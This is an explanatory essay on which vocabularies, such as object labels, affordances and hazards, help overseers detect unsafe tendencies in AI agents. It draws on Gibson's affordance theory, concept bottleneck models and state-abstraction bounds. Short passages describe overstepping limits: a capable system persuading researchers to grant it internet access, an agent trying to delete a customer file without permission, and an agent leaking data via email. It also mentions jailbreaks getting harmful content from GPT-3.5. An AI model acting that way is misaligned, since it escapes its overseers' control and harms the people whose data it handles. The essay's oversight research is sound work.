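# Object labels or possible actions: which vocabulary should overseers of AI agents use?

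## Two ways to describe what an agent is doing

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as moving a robot arm or sending commands to other software. An overseer is the person or system that watches an agent and can correct, restrict or stop it. No human overseer can follow every camera frame or every number inside the agent's neural network, so overseers work from descriptions. An oversight vocabulary is the fixed set of terms used to describe an agent's situation and behaviour to an overseer, or to write down the agent's limits. Some vocabularies name the things around the agent, while others name the actions open to it. It is an open question which kind better helps an overseer see that an agent is inclined to act unsafely, and which makes better rules.

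Suppose a household robot's owner has told it to heat a potato. The potato and a metal spoon are on a plate inside a microwave, which is off with its door shut. If the robot presses the start button, the spoon may spark and start a fire. This scene adapts a task that Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues wrote for *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards. We can describe this kitchen in four vocabularies, and it helps to compare each description with one in the same vocabulary of a second kitchen, where the spoon is wooden.

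| Vocabulary | Metal spoon | Wooden spoon |
|---|---|---|
| Object labels | microwave, plate, potato, spoon | microwave, plate, potato, spoon |
| Objects with properties and relations | spoon is metal; spoon and potato on plate; plate in microwave; microwave off | spoon is wooden; the rest the same |
| Affordances | can heat the potato; can take out the spoon; can cause sparks by switching on | can heat the potato; can take out the spoon |
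| Hazards | switching on a microwave that contains a metal object | none |

### The terms in each vocabulary

An object label is a term for what a thing is, such as "spoon", whoever is acting. Overseers already know a good deal about the objects that labels name, so anyone who reads "fork" and "toaster" in the same instruction can recognize the danger. Some dangers depend only on the kind of object. Farag and colleagues' list of hazards attaches no property to putting a sharp object on a chair, since a knife there is dangerous whatever its state. But the label "spoon" covers both the spoon that sparks and the one that doesn't, so an overseer with only the labels has to guess which it is. A machine overseer has the same problem. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) make this point about an earlier robot system in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned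 Safety*. In that system, a language model inferred hazards from labels that other software had extracted from an image, and the set of labels limited the context the model could use.

A property is a feature of one object, such as being metal, hot or switched on. A relation is a fact about two or more objects, such as the distance between them or whether one is inside the other. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, built a small vocabulary of properties and relations. It has eight states (cooked, dusty, frozen, hot, open, stained, switched on, wet), three relations (inside, on top of, next to) and a list of tags for features such as material and function. In these terms, the spoon has the tag for metal, the spoon is on top of the plate, and the plate is inside the microwave. Because the system records only direct support,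 a reader has to combine the last two entries to learn that the spoon is in the microwave. Farag and colleagues handle the same difficulty by listing metal in a microwave three times, once loose and twice at different depths of nesting.

Relations between objects can make an ordinary action unsafe. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) single out support, containment and proximity in *SafeRelBench*. For example, moving a tray is harmless unless something heavy is standing on it.

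An affordance is an action that a situation makes possible for a particular agent. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word with animals in mind, and roboticists later adopted it. *Visual Affordance Prediction* (2025), a survey, defines affordances as the potential actions that objects in a scene offer to an agent. A negative affordance is one whose use would do harm, such as "can cause sparks by switching on". The kitchen robot has this affordance, but a robot vacuum cleaner on the floor below doesn't, because it can't reach the button. The two robots differ in embodiment, meaning the body, tools and permissions through which an agent acts. A software agent's permission to delete a customer file is part of its embodiment, as an arm is part of the robot's.

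Writers use "affordance" inconsistently. The annotation guidelines in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) apply it to intrinsic states of objects, such as open or closed, empty or full, which are properties in the sense above. Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, assign affordances by object type, so every chair is movable and every door openable, and then track whether anyone has moved the chair or opened the door. An affordance that follows automatically from a label adds no information, though it may spare the overseer a step of inference. The distinction is also unclear in Sima and colleagues' tags, since "flammable" and "heat source" describe objects but already hint at what could happen. As a practical check, if a description stays the same when the agent is swapped for a robot without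 an arm, its terms are probably not affordances in the strict sense.

A hazard is a combination of action and circumstances that leads to harm. Farag and colleagues describe each hazard by an action, the relevant categories of object, and the properties whose values determine whether the action is dangerous. For the potato, the action is switching on, the objects are the microwave and the spoon, and the properties are material and location. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues instead list two objects, a description of the hazard, and a spatial relation to avoid. Coffee near a laptop becomes "cup", "laptop", "spill hazard", "avoid above". This form suits harms that a robot can avoid by changing its path. If the owner asks the robot to put a metal cup in the microwave, no path makes the task safe, and their system has a separate function for refusing it.

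Some writers use "hazard" for the thing itself. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and danger as the visible occurrence of its physical consequence. By these definitions, the spoon in the idle microwave is already a hazard, and the first spark is danger. The combined sense suits oversight better because the same circumstances can be safe for one action and unsafe for another. In Sima and colleagues' example, a dusty plate is safe until the robot intends to put food on it. The combined sense fits less well where harm needs no further action, as with a tap the robot has left running, and Sima and colleagues treat such cases as a separate class.

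### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

None of the four descriptions settles whether the robot will press the button. That depends on its action tendency, meaning how likely it is to take an action available to it. Any cook can start a fire, for example, but very few are inclined to. Vo and Phung, who also use the term "action tendencies", look for them in robot models by checking whether a model's first predicted movement would bring the gripper closer to a visible harm or further from it.

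More often, an overseer has to infer a tendency from a record of many episodes, and then the choice of vocabulary matters. Suppose the robot has switched on a microwave with a spoon inside, then with a fork, then with a bowl under foil. A log of object labels would show three different scenes. A log of affordances would show the same entry three times, "could cause sparks by switching on, and did", which makes the pattern easy to see. A log of properties would also reveal the pattern if someone had thought to include "metal". Affordance terms lose their advantage if they are too broad. If the log's only entry is "can switch on an appliance", the three dangerous episodes look the same as hundreds of harmless ones.

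The comparison can also easily end up unfair. Affordance and hazard terms name an action, unlike labels and properties, so an overseer with affordances may do better simply from knowing what the robot could do next. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier navigation method, which produced the same hazard map for a scene whatever the robot's task. A fair trial would give both overseers the robot's instruction and its planned next step.

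### Concept bottlenecks

An overseer's vocabulary usually sits outside the agent, and then nothing guarantees that the agent's own decisions rest on the same terms. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a model to decide only from values of human-readable concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an input x, say an X-ray, into concepts such as "bone spur", and f turns those concepts into a prediction. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the version for agents as two functions:

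g(s) = [c₁(s), …, cₖ(s)]  (situation to concepts)

a = π(g(s))  (concepts to action)

Here s is the situation, each concept c is 0 or 1, and the policy π picks the action a. If g wrongly outputs 0 for "metal in microwave", an overseer can change it to 1, and π then picks an action again using the corrected concepts.

The arrangement works only if the concept values carry no information beyond the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a failure called leakage, in which the last stage of the model relies on other information carried by the concept values. Reading the concepts then misleads the overseer, and correcting them has less effect than it should. For agents without a bottleneck, researchers can instead look for features, which are directions or units inside the neural network that they can describe in words.

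The two functions don't determine what the concepts should be. "Spoon present", "metal in microwave" and "switching on would cause sparks" would all fit. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses such bottlenecks, leaves the choice open and notes that most work assumes concepts are easy to perceive. That assumption favours labels and visible properties.

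### Explaining, warning and making rules

Overseers use a vocabulary to explain an agent's past actions, warn of upcoming ones, and state rules. A vocabulary may work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

After a fire, the owner wants to know what went wrong and what to change. "There was a metal spoon on the plate" is a useful explanation, while "the robot was able to cause sparks" is close to useless. Affordances can still help explain a problem when the listener has to act on it. Halilovic and colleagues imagine a library robot that can't reach a bookshelf because a cabinet is in the way. Telling the listener that opening the cabinet would clear the route is more useful than telling them that it blocks the route.

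A warning has to arrive before the action, and the overseer has to grasp it quickly. "Switching on now can cause sparks" is easy to grasp. A full list of objects and properties may include the same danger, but the scenes in *CAPSafe* hold 96 objects on average, and the overseer would have to find the two that matter. A warning also requires a forecast of the agent's next action. In Sima and colleagues' system, the planner predicts its own next action, and the system checks that prediction against the recorded state of the room.

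A rule that covers more hazards can be harder to check. "Never switch on a microwave with metal inside" is easy to check, but it doesn't cover a sponge in the microwave, so Farag and colleagues have to list that hazard separately. "Never do anything that can start a fire" covers both, as well as the candle in the drawer, but someone has to work out whether each action can start a fire.

Many working rules mix the two vocabularies. In Sima and colleagues' rule for clean food, one part describes a state (the plate is dusty or stained), another describes an intended action (putting food on it), and a third gives the condition that must hold before the action (the plate is neither dusty nor stained). They say a robot with different abilities needs only a new version of the action part. Yang and colleagues likewise require each safety condition to hold before a particular risky action, so their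 scoring detects when a robot reaches the right final state by an unsafe order of steps.

### How to judge a vocabulary

The description should differ whenever the danger differs. Raman and colleagues give a formal version of this requirement for agents, in which g(s) and g(s′) should differ if the best action in situation s is not the best action in situation s′. They measure how far a vocabulary falls short by its abstraction error, the largest difference in action values between two situations that the vocabulary describes identically. An action's value is the reward the agent can expect, now and later, after taking it. If switching on is worth 1 with the wooden spoon and −10 with the metal one, object labels have an abstraction error of at least 11, because they give both kitchens the same description. Adding "metal" separates the two. The measure tracks danger only if the values count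 harm. For a robot rewarded only for hot potatoes, switching on might have the same value in both kitchens.

A vocabulary could pass that test by having a term for every visible detail, so it also matters whether people or machines can detect the terms reliably. This can be difficult, since a silver plastic spoon looks much like a metal one. Koh and colleagues distinguish concept accuracy (how well g recovers the true concepts) from task accuracy (how well the whole model predicts the answer). The guidelines in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* do not allow annotators to state a temperature unless the picture confirms it, for instance by showing steam. *Visual Affordance Prediction* treats affordances as no easier to estimate from an image than physical properties, so using them would not avoid the problem. *CAPSafe* gives models a complete written description of each scene, so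 it can test their reasoning about danger but not their ability to recognize what is in an image.

The last question is whether overseers judge better with these terms than with others. Even correct and detectable terms could overwhelm overseers or lead them to approve whatever the display doesn't flag. Only trials with overseers can settle this, and the dissertation on reinforcement learning identifies more human-focused studies of concept bottlenecks as the most pressing need.

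Few studies directly compare object labels with affordances, and none of the works above does so to spot unsafe tendencies. Halilovic and colleagues come closest, comparing a method that ranks pairs of object and affordance with a baseline that ranks objects by how close they are to the robot's path. But the task is to find what blocks a route through a simulated library, no human overseer takes part, and the robot has no harmful tendency to discover. The evidence therefore has to come from conceptual work in psychology, proofs about state descriptions, experiments on people, trained models, and tests of household and software agents. Most of it addresses only part of the problem. For example, a proof can establish that two kitchens share a description, but not whether a supervisor watching forty robots would notice the spoon.

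## What Gibson's theory of affordances does and does not provide

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, Gibson defined affordances as what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". He had already used the noun in *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966). He wanted a term that referred to both an animal and its surroundings. He was explaining how animals see, so his theory needs some adjustment before it can help someone oversee a robot, and parts of it don't carry over at all.

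The ground is his simplest example. A surface affords support if it is nearly level, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Gibson often wrote affordances as adjectives ending in "-able", so that firm ground is "stand-on-able" and the edge of a cliff is "fall-off-able". His condition for grasping, which he took from the 1966 book, is precise enough to write as a rule:

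graspable(object, agent) if width of object < span of agent's hand

By this rule, a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, and a robot whose gripper opens to three inches can grasp neither. Applying the rule requires one measurement of the object and one of the body, but not the object's name.

Gibson thought names were dispensable more generally. The same stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and people who can see how to use it may call it whatever they like. Work in robotics gives this some support. *Grounding human-object interaction to affordance behavior in multimodal datasets* (Henlein, Gopinath and colleagues, 2023) cites several demonstrations that a robot can handle an object successfully by perceiving its function, without having a name for it.

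He also claimed that people normally notice what an object affords and pay little attention to its separate qualities, such as colour and texture. An affordance is a fixed combination of many variables, and he wrote that "one might guess" that the combination is easier to perceive than each variable on its own. If the guess is right, it is a good reason to give overseers affordance terms. But Gibson was thinking mainly of what things afford the perceiver. In his account, a child starts with what she can sit on or grasp, and has to learn what the same things afford other people. An overseer has to learn what things afford a body quite unlike a human one. A robot's owner may see a hot baking tray as something nobody can pick up, when the robot's metal gripper could lift it onto a plastic worktop.

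### Harm to the agent and harm by the agent

Gibson gave several examples of negative affordances. The edge of a cliff affords walking on one side and falling on the other. A knife affords cutting or getting cut, depending on how one handles it. A piece of metal affords grasping, unless it carries a current, in which case it affords an electric shock.

In all of these examples, the harm comes to the animal that perceives the affordance. But a robot that switches on a microwave with a spoon inside may be undamaged by the resulting fire. Overseers need a wider definition that includes harm to people and their property, which Gibson's explanation of why animals notice danger doesn't cover. Vetter's *Perceiving Potentiality* summarizes the evolutionary version of that explanation, which is that evolution has shaped perception to help animals survive, and animals need to know about affordances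 to survive. That might explain why a goat notices a cliff, but it gives us no reason to expect a robot to notice a danger to its owner.

### Whose property is it?

Gibson described an affordance as equally a fact of the environment and a fact of behaviour. Vetter calls him somewhat evasive about what he meant by this. Researchers still disagree about the definition, according to OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science.

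Some theorists treat affordances as dispositions. A disposition is a property such as solubility, which a sugar lump has even when dry. The psychologist Michael Turvey took this view and located affordances in the environment. *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003) rejects this view and assigns affordances to the animal and its environment taken together. Scarantino's *Affordances Explained*, published the same year, defends the dispositional view and analyses affordances in terms of background circumstances, triggering circumstances and manifestations.

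For an overseer, the dispute is partly about what to record. If affordances belonged to objects alone, one table of objects could serve every robot in a building. If they belong to pairs of objects and agents, the table needs an entry for each pair, and some entries go out of date when a robot gets a longer arm, even though nothing in the room has changed. Neither camp denies that different animals can do different things with the same object, so recording the agent is sensible either way. If affordances belong to whole systems, the table also needs entries for groups of agents, because two robots may be able to lift a wardrobe together when neither can lift it alone.

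Scarantino's three parts make a useful format whichever camp is right. In the kitchen, the background is that the microwave has power, the spoon is inside and the robot can reach the button. The trigger is pressing the button, and the manifestation is sparks. Unlike "can cause sparks" on its own, an entry in this form shows the overseer several ways to intervene, such as cutting the power or taking out the spoon.

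### Real, perceived and conventional uses

In 1988 the design writer Donald Norman borrowed the word "affordance" for actions that a person can readily perceive. In a room with an armchair and a softball, Gibson's definition includes throwing the chair and sitting on the ball, because both are physically possible. Norman's covers only the more obvious actions of sitting on the chair and throwing the ball. He later explained that he hadn't intended to narrow the term, and in 2013 he added the word "signifier" for a cue that shows people where to act. By then many interface designers had adopted the narrower sense, so "affordance" in a document about software could have either meaning.

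The difference matters more when there is an overseer, because two observers can then be wrong about what is possible. Another design researcher, William Gaver, called an affordance hidden if it is real but the actor doesn't perceive it, and false if the actor perceives it but it isn't real. If a robot mistakes a metal spoon for a plastic one, the possibility of starting a fire is hidden from it, and it may start one by accident. It is more worrying if the agent perceives a harmful affordance that the overseer has missed.

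False affordances do little direct harm, but they can be very informative. Suppose a software agent tries to delete a customer file and fails because it doesn't have permission. A strict record of affordances would omit the attempt, since the agent could not delete the file. Yet the attempt is good evidence of what the agent would do if it had permission.

Henlein and colleagues distinguish an object's conventional uses from merely possible ones. They use the linguist James Pustejovsky's term "telic affordance" for an action that fits an object's usual purpose, such as drinking from a cup or reading a book. Lifting the cup by its handle is a Gibsonian affordance, which depends only on the cup's structure. They treat telic affordances as a subset of Gibsonian ones, and they used this distinction to label people's actions in 1,200 photographs, 120 for each of ten kinds of object, including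 knives, dogs and umbrellas. A telic affordance also has a "habitat", the arrangement that has to be in place before the object can serve its purpose. A chair, for example, has to be upright with its seat clear.

A conventional use of an object can still be unsafe. The robot that heats a potato next to a metal spoon is using the microwave for its intended purpose, but the habitat is wrong, because a microwave should have no metal in it before anyone switches it on. Many household safety rules have this form, and habitats would be a natural way to write them. Many unconventional uses are also harmless, such as holding a door open with a screwdriver. A record of telic affordances would help an overseer notice when an agent departs from normal use, but the overseer would still have to find out why.

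### Can an overseer simply see what is possible?

Gibson's most radical claim was that animals perceive affordances directly. He meant that the light reaching the eye carries enough information to specify what a surface or object affords, so the animal doesn't have to infer it. If this held for overseers too, a good camera feed might serve them better than any vocabulary.

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, argued that Gibson's claim of direct perception is empty unless he restricts what a perceiver can pick up. Without a restriction, we could say that people recognize a shoe by picking up the property of being a shoe, which all shoes share. That explains nothing, and we could say the same about how an expert recognizes a genuine Leonardo.

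They think the most promising restriction is to properties that figure in scientific laws about light. The overlap of two surfaces qualifies, because laws connect it to breaks in the pattern of light. Edibility probably doesn't, because no law describes how edible things as a class reflect light. Edible things often share a colour or a shape, and laws do connect colours and shapes to light. But a perceiver who goes from the colour of a berry to its edibility is making an inference, and Gibson said that no inference takes place.

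Mistakes cause a similar problem. Someone who eats a poisonous berry can't have picked up its edibility, because it isn't edible. On the conventional account, she wrongly inferred from its appearance that it was edible. Gibson attributed such mistakes to missing or misleading information in the light, as when an adult walks into a closed glass door or infants refuse to crawl across a sheet of glass above a drop. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it inconceivable that perception and misperception depend on different kinds of mechanism, so they wanted one theory to cover both.

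Gibson's followers replied in the same journal that year. They said that whether light specifies affordances was an empirical question, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn had treated it as a question of logic. They also thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain how someone comes to believe that a shape is a man, while Gibson wanted to explain how an animal keeps its balance or steers between trees. An animal that is unsure what it is looking at can move and look again.

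The reply may well be right about animals, but it doesn't help most overseers. Someone reading a log depends on what a machine recorded, and usually can't look at the microwave from another angle. The software that wrote "can cause sparks" inferred it, perhaps from the shine on the spoon, and might have been wrong. An overseer who sees only that conclusion can't tell whether it is right, but if the log also includes "spoon is metal, judging by its shine", the overseer knows what to check. So there is a good case for displaying an affordance with the properties that support it, especially where a false alarm or a missed one would have serious consequences.

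### No one can list every use

Anyone who builds an affordance vocabulary has to decide which affordances to include. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that no such list can be complete. A screwdriver is for tightening screws, but people can also use it to open a tin of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or stab someone. The paper calls the number of uses indefinite because no one can state them all in advance, but it doesn't claim that the number is infinite. We also can't deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an engine block is heavy enough to be a paperweight doesn't tell us that its corners are good for cracking coconuts.

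Roli and colleagues accept, as an exception, that a planning program could work out how to crack coconuts on the block if it had three pieces of information: that the block has sharp, rigid corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that breakable things break when they hit such corners. This suggests that overseers could do without a list of uses if they had a good enough stock of properties and general rules. Roli and colleagues would answer that nobody can complete that stock either. They compare a computer program's world to a box of Lego bricks, which can be combined in a vast number of ways, all fixed by the bricks' shapes. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can join and reshape the bricks in ways that no list of shapes covers.

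The paper then argues that only living things can discover new uses for things, and that AI systems never will. This is much less convincing. One premise is that an AI agent's actions do not arise from the history of its internal organization. *Thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a language model's weights are the product of just such a history. Current AI agents also regularly improvise, for example by writing a short program when they lack the right tool. This makes oversight harder, because an overseer can't rely on the designers to list every way an agent might use things.

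The objection matters less in practice because overseers need to know only the harmful uses of a screwdriver, and they can start from the harm. A rule against starting fires covers even methods that nobody has thought of yet, though whoever applies it may overlook one. Overseers can also allow only the uses on a list. Forgetting a use then causes some inconvenience, whereas leaving one off a list of prohibitions could lead to a house burning down. But an agent can still use a permitted action for a new purpose. For example, an agent allowed to send email could leak a customer file.

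Object lists do not avoid the problem, even though the things in a room seem countable. Roli and colleagues point out that how we divide something into parts depends on what we think it is for. We divide a car into an engine, wheels and so on if it is for transport, but differently if it is for frying eggs, when the hot engine block matters most. Similarly, we could list a microwave as one entry in an inventory or as a door, a turntable and a start button.

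Even a complete list of objects, at an agreed level of detail, leaves out the dangers. The 96 objects in an average *CAPSafe* scene form 4,560 pairs, any of which might be dangerous under some action. The overseer still has the open-ended task of working out those dangers while reading the list.

One advantage of labels is that an overseer who reads "screwdriver" may think of stabbing without any prompting, whereas one who reads "can tighten screws, can open paint tins" may assume that somebody has already considered the other possibilities. An affordance list should therefore be marked as incomplete, and it is probably safer to keep the object's name next to it.

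### From possibility to tendency

Overseers most want to know which possible action an agent is inclined to take, and even a perfect list of affordances would leave this out. Gibson excluded it deliberately. The gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had earlier written that a postbox invites people to post letters only when they have a letter to post, and he called this the postbox's "demand character". Kurt Lewin similarly described objects as attracting or repelling a person. Gibson agreed that objects have meaning for action but denied that this meaning changes with the observer's needs. In his account, a postbox always affords posting letters to people who live somewhere with a postal service. He warned against confusing this with the temporary attraction it has for someone with a letter to post.

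An agent's tendencies are closer to Koffka's attraction than to Gibson's affordances. Gibson left goals out of his definition of affordances, but some writers include them. Roli and colleagues, for instance, define affordances as relations relevant to an agent's goals. An overseer who adopted that definition would have to know the agent's goals before listing its affordances, and those goals are often what the overseer is trying to discover.

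In 2023 Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, drew a similar distinction for AI systems. Their paper for auditors, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, uses "available affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access. It classes what the system could then do as one of three kinds of capability.

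Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any resources. A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to converse, even though it can't talk to anyone until someone loads it. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do right now with what it has. A model that knows how to browse the web has no contextual capability to browse if it is offline. Reachable capabilities also include what the system could do after acquiring more resources. Sharkey and colleagues' example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could browse to an online calculator to add them. Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities.

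Propensity is their word for an action tendency. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content. Users who found a way around its training, known as a jailbreak, could still get such content from it, so it had the capability all along. We can apply the same terms to the kitchen robot:

| Term | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|
| Available affordances | a working arm, a microwave within reach, electric power |
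| Contextual capability | can switch on the microwave with the spoon inside |
| Reachable capability | can light a candle after fetching matches from the next room |
| Absolute capability | could leave a gas hob burning, in a house that had one |
| Propensity | how often it switches on a microwave with metal inside |

An affordance in Gibson's sense, an action open to the agent now, is closest to what Sharkey and colleagues call a contextual capability. A display of current affordances could therefore miss dangers that the agent can reach only through intermediate steps. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a very capable system whose only connection to the world is a terminal for talking to researchers. It can do almost nothing directly, but it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access. They recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, since new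 tools or permissions extend what it can do without any change to the model.

Overseers can use an affordance vocabulary to rule out a harmful action, but not to show that an agent is likely to take one. Let A(s) be the set of actions available to an agent in situation s, and let π(a | s) be the probability that it takes action a there. Then π(a | s) is 0 if a is not in A(s), and can be anything from 0 to 1 if it is. Two robots with identical arms in identical kitchens have identical affordances, even if one always removes the spoon and the other never does. A more capable robot also has a longer list of harmful affordances, however well it behaves, so the length of the list is a poor warning sign.

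Tendencies are also harder to establish than capabilities. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an auditor can demonstrate a dangerous capability by producing it once, in any setting. To demonstrate a tendency, the auditor has to know what the system does in all settings, or at least in a representative sample, and the number of possible settings is enormous. Suppose a robot meets 100 microwaves with metal inside and switches on none of them. If the trials are independent, the true rate at which it switches them on could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across 10,000 similar kitchens, that rate could lead to nearly 300 dangerous starts.

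An overseer therefore can't measure an agent's tendency with an affordance vocabulary alone, but can use one to record how often the agent could have done the harmful thing. The tendency is the share of those opportunities that the agent took, so three dangerous starts out of three opportunities suggest a very different robot from three out of 3,000. A log of object labels doesn't give the number of opportunities unless someone goes back and works out which spoons were metal. The overseer should also keep separate counts for different conditions. GPT-3.5's refusals of ordinary requests were a poor guide to what it would do after a jailbreak, and a single average over both would have hidden the difference.

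## Formal results: when a vocabulary hides a danger

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have worked out mathematically what an agent can lose when different states share a description. A state is everything about a situation that affects what can happen next, such as what is in the microwave, where the robot is standing and how hot the plate is. A practical vocabulary can't record all of this, so it sorts states into groups and gives each group one description. Researchers call this grouping a state abstraction. Anyone who has only the description must respond in the same way to every state in the group, which is fine if one response suits them all. A description can safely leave out whether a plate is blue or green, but if the robot is about to start the microwave, the description needs to include whether the spoon inside is metal or wooden.

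The theory was originally meant to reduce the computation needed for planning. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) notes that the number of states a robot has to consider grows exponentially with the number of objects it handles. Grouping only identical states does little to reduce that number, because often no two are identical, so the paper studies how much performance an agent loses when similar states are grouped.

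### How much a description can cost

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The agent's discounted total is then at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s if the agent acts well afterwards.

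Raman and colleagues define the Q-distance between two states as the largest difference in value for any one action:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

A vocabulary's abstraction error, written ε, is the largest Q-distance it hides. Using Abel and colleagues' theorem, they show that an agent restricted to the vocabulary loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best agent that sees everything.

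Their smallest example has four places in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay, and it earns 1 for each step it begins at place 1 or 3. It may use only one term, either "even-numbered" or "divisible by three". The table gives the return (total discounted reward) for γ = 0.9, a value that reproduces the published averages of 9.5 and 9.1.

| Starting place | Return with "even-numbered" | Return with "divisible by three" |
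|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.07 |

With "even-numbered", the agent can stay where there is a reward and move where there isn't. "Divisible by three" picks out only place 3, so the agent has to do the same thing at places 1, 2 and 4. Its best plan is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches place 3, even though staying would be better at place 1. The abstraction error is 0 for "even-numbered" and 1.9 for "divisible by three", which is the difference between the value of staying at place 1 (10) and at place 2 (8.1).

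For an error of 1.9, the bound on the loss is 380, but the largest loss in the table is 0.9 and no agent can earn more than 10. Even an error of ε = 0.1 gives a bound of 20 when γ = 0.9, so it rules out no possible loss. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches the greatest possible return. This happens at ε = 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and at ε = 0.005 for γ = 0.99, where returns can reach 100.

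The losses can still be real. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) derives a different bound, on what an agent can lose in a single episode, that is tight up to a constant factor. In the worst case, no agent can avoid the loss caused by a poor abstraction. But the older bound gives a dependable guarantee only at ε = 0, where the agent loses nothing.

### What an overseer needs beyond the best action

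An agent can still choose the best action when its vocabulary has a large abstraction error. Suppose the best action in two kitchens is to open the door, but pressing start would be a disaster in one and a nuisance in the other. The agent doesn't need to tell the kitchens apart to choose correctly, but its overseer does need to, because the agent may press start anyway. Overseers therefore need descriptions that differ whenever the value of any action differs, which is more than an agent needs to choose well.

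Checking only that each pair of grouped states shares a good action can also miss a danger when the group has more than two states. For example, a robot might be able to heat food in a microwave, in an oven or on a hob, but have one word, "dish", for three containers. A metal pan is unsafe in the microwave, a glass dish is unsafe on the hob, and a ceramic pot with a plastic handle is unsafe in the oven. Any two of them share a safe method, but no method is safe for all three. Li and Shen (2026) analyse conflicts of this kind in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*. They prove that if there are m possible responses, it is enough to check groups of up to m states. Their example is artificial, and a candidate they found by searching ordinary-language requests did not hold up on retesting. The Q-distance would detect the problem with the dishes,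 since microwaving is safe for the glass dish and dangerous for the metal pan.

Li and Shen also measured how much a thin description worsens decisions in practice. They had SmolLM2, a small language model, respond to each of a set of requests in three ways: by asking for clarification, refusing or assisting. Two people rated the responses for safety, usefulness and other qualities, and the researchers turned the ratings into a loss between 0 and 1. They then calculated the lowest average loss possible for a controller that chooses among the three responses but receives only the policy in force and two on/off features from inside the network. On 96 requests, this loss was 0.117 higher than with full information for one set of features, and 0.108 higher for another. Training could not close that gap, because the controller's input lacks the necessary information.

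A poor vocabulary can make an overseer too strict as well as too lenient. In one example, one request asked for help with an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral, while another asked for fabricated supporting documents. The policy was the same and both features were off for both requests, so the controller could not tell them apart. Assisting had a loss of 0 for the harmless request and 0.8 for the fabrication. The best single response was to refuse both, at an average loss of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for a controller that could distinguish them.

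### Choosing terms automatically

Raman and colleagues used Q-distance to choose terms for concept bottlenecks. Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection, starts with a bank of candidate terms and a limit on how many it may keep. It uses the action values of an agent trained without a bottleneck to compute the Q-distance between pairs of situations that this agent met. It then looks for the terms that minimize the total Q-distance between situations with the same description. The chosen terms must also give different descriptions to the two situations in a fixed share, normally 75%, of the pairs that call for different actions.

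They tested it on five tasks, keeping a quarter of the candidate terms each time. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), fetching a key to open a door (MiniGrid), two Atari games, and choosing insulin doses for a simulated patient (Glucose). The rival methods picked terms at random, by how much they varied between situations, or by how well they accounted for differences in action values one at a time. In a separate test with undertrained agents and detectors, a simulated user corrected a random half of the terms while the agent was running.

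| Task | Gain over the best rival, with error-free terms | Gain over the best rival, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pong | none | 4% |
| Glucose | 44% | not tested |

The gains after corrections matter most for oversight, because they suggest that an overseer's corrections help more when the decision depends on the terms in the vocabulary. But the gains in the Atari games are small. Raman and colleagues also tried the method on bird photographs, for which earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 terms by hand. The algorithm picked the same 112, but so did simply choosing the terms that vary most.

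The MiniGrid results give a little evidence about affordances, though from only one small game. Eight of the 44 candidate terms record whether something blocks the agent's way up, down, left or right. These are close to affordances, since they determine whether the agent can move. The other 36 mostly describe positions and directions. On average the algorithm kept a quarter of each kind (two of the eight and nine of the 36), so it favored neither.

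Raman and colleagues prove that one version of the algorithm finds the lowest possible abstraction error for a given number of terms. That version has to separate pairs of situations strictly in order of distance, a requirement they dropped in the experiments because it hurt performance. The experimental version relies on a total over all pairs, which can be low even if the vocabulary fails to separate two situations that an overseer badly needs to tell apart. A safety vocabulary should probably keep the stricter version, even though it would perform somewhat worse.

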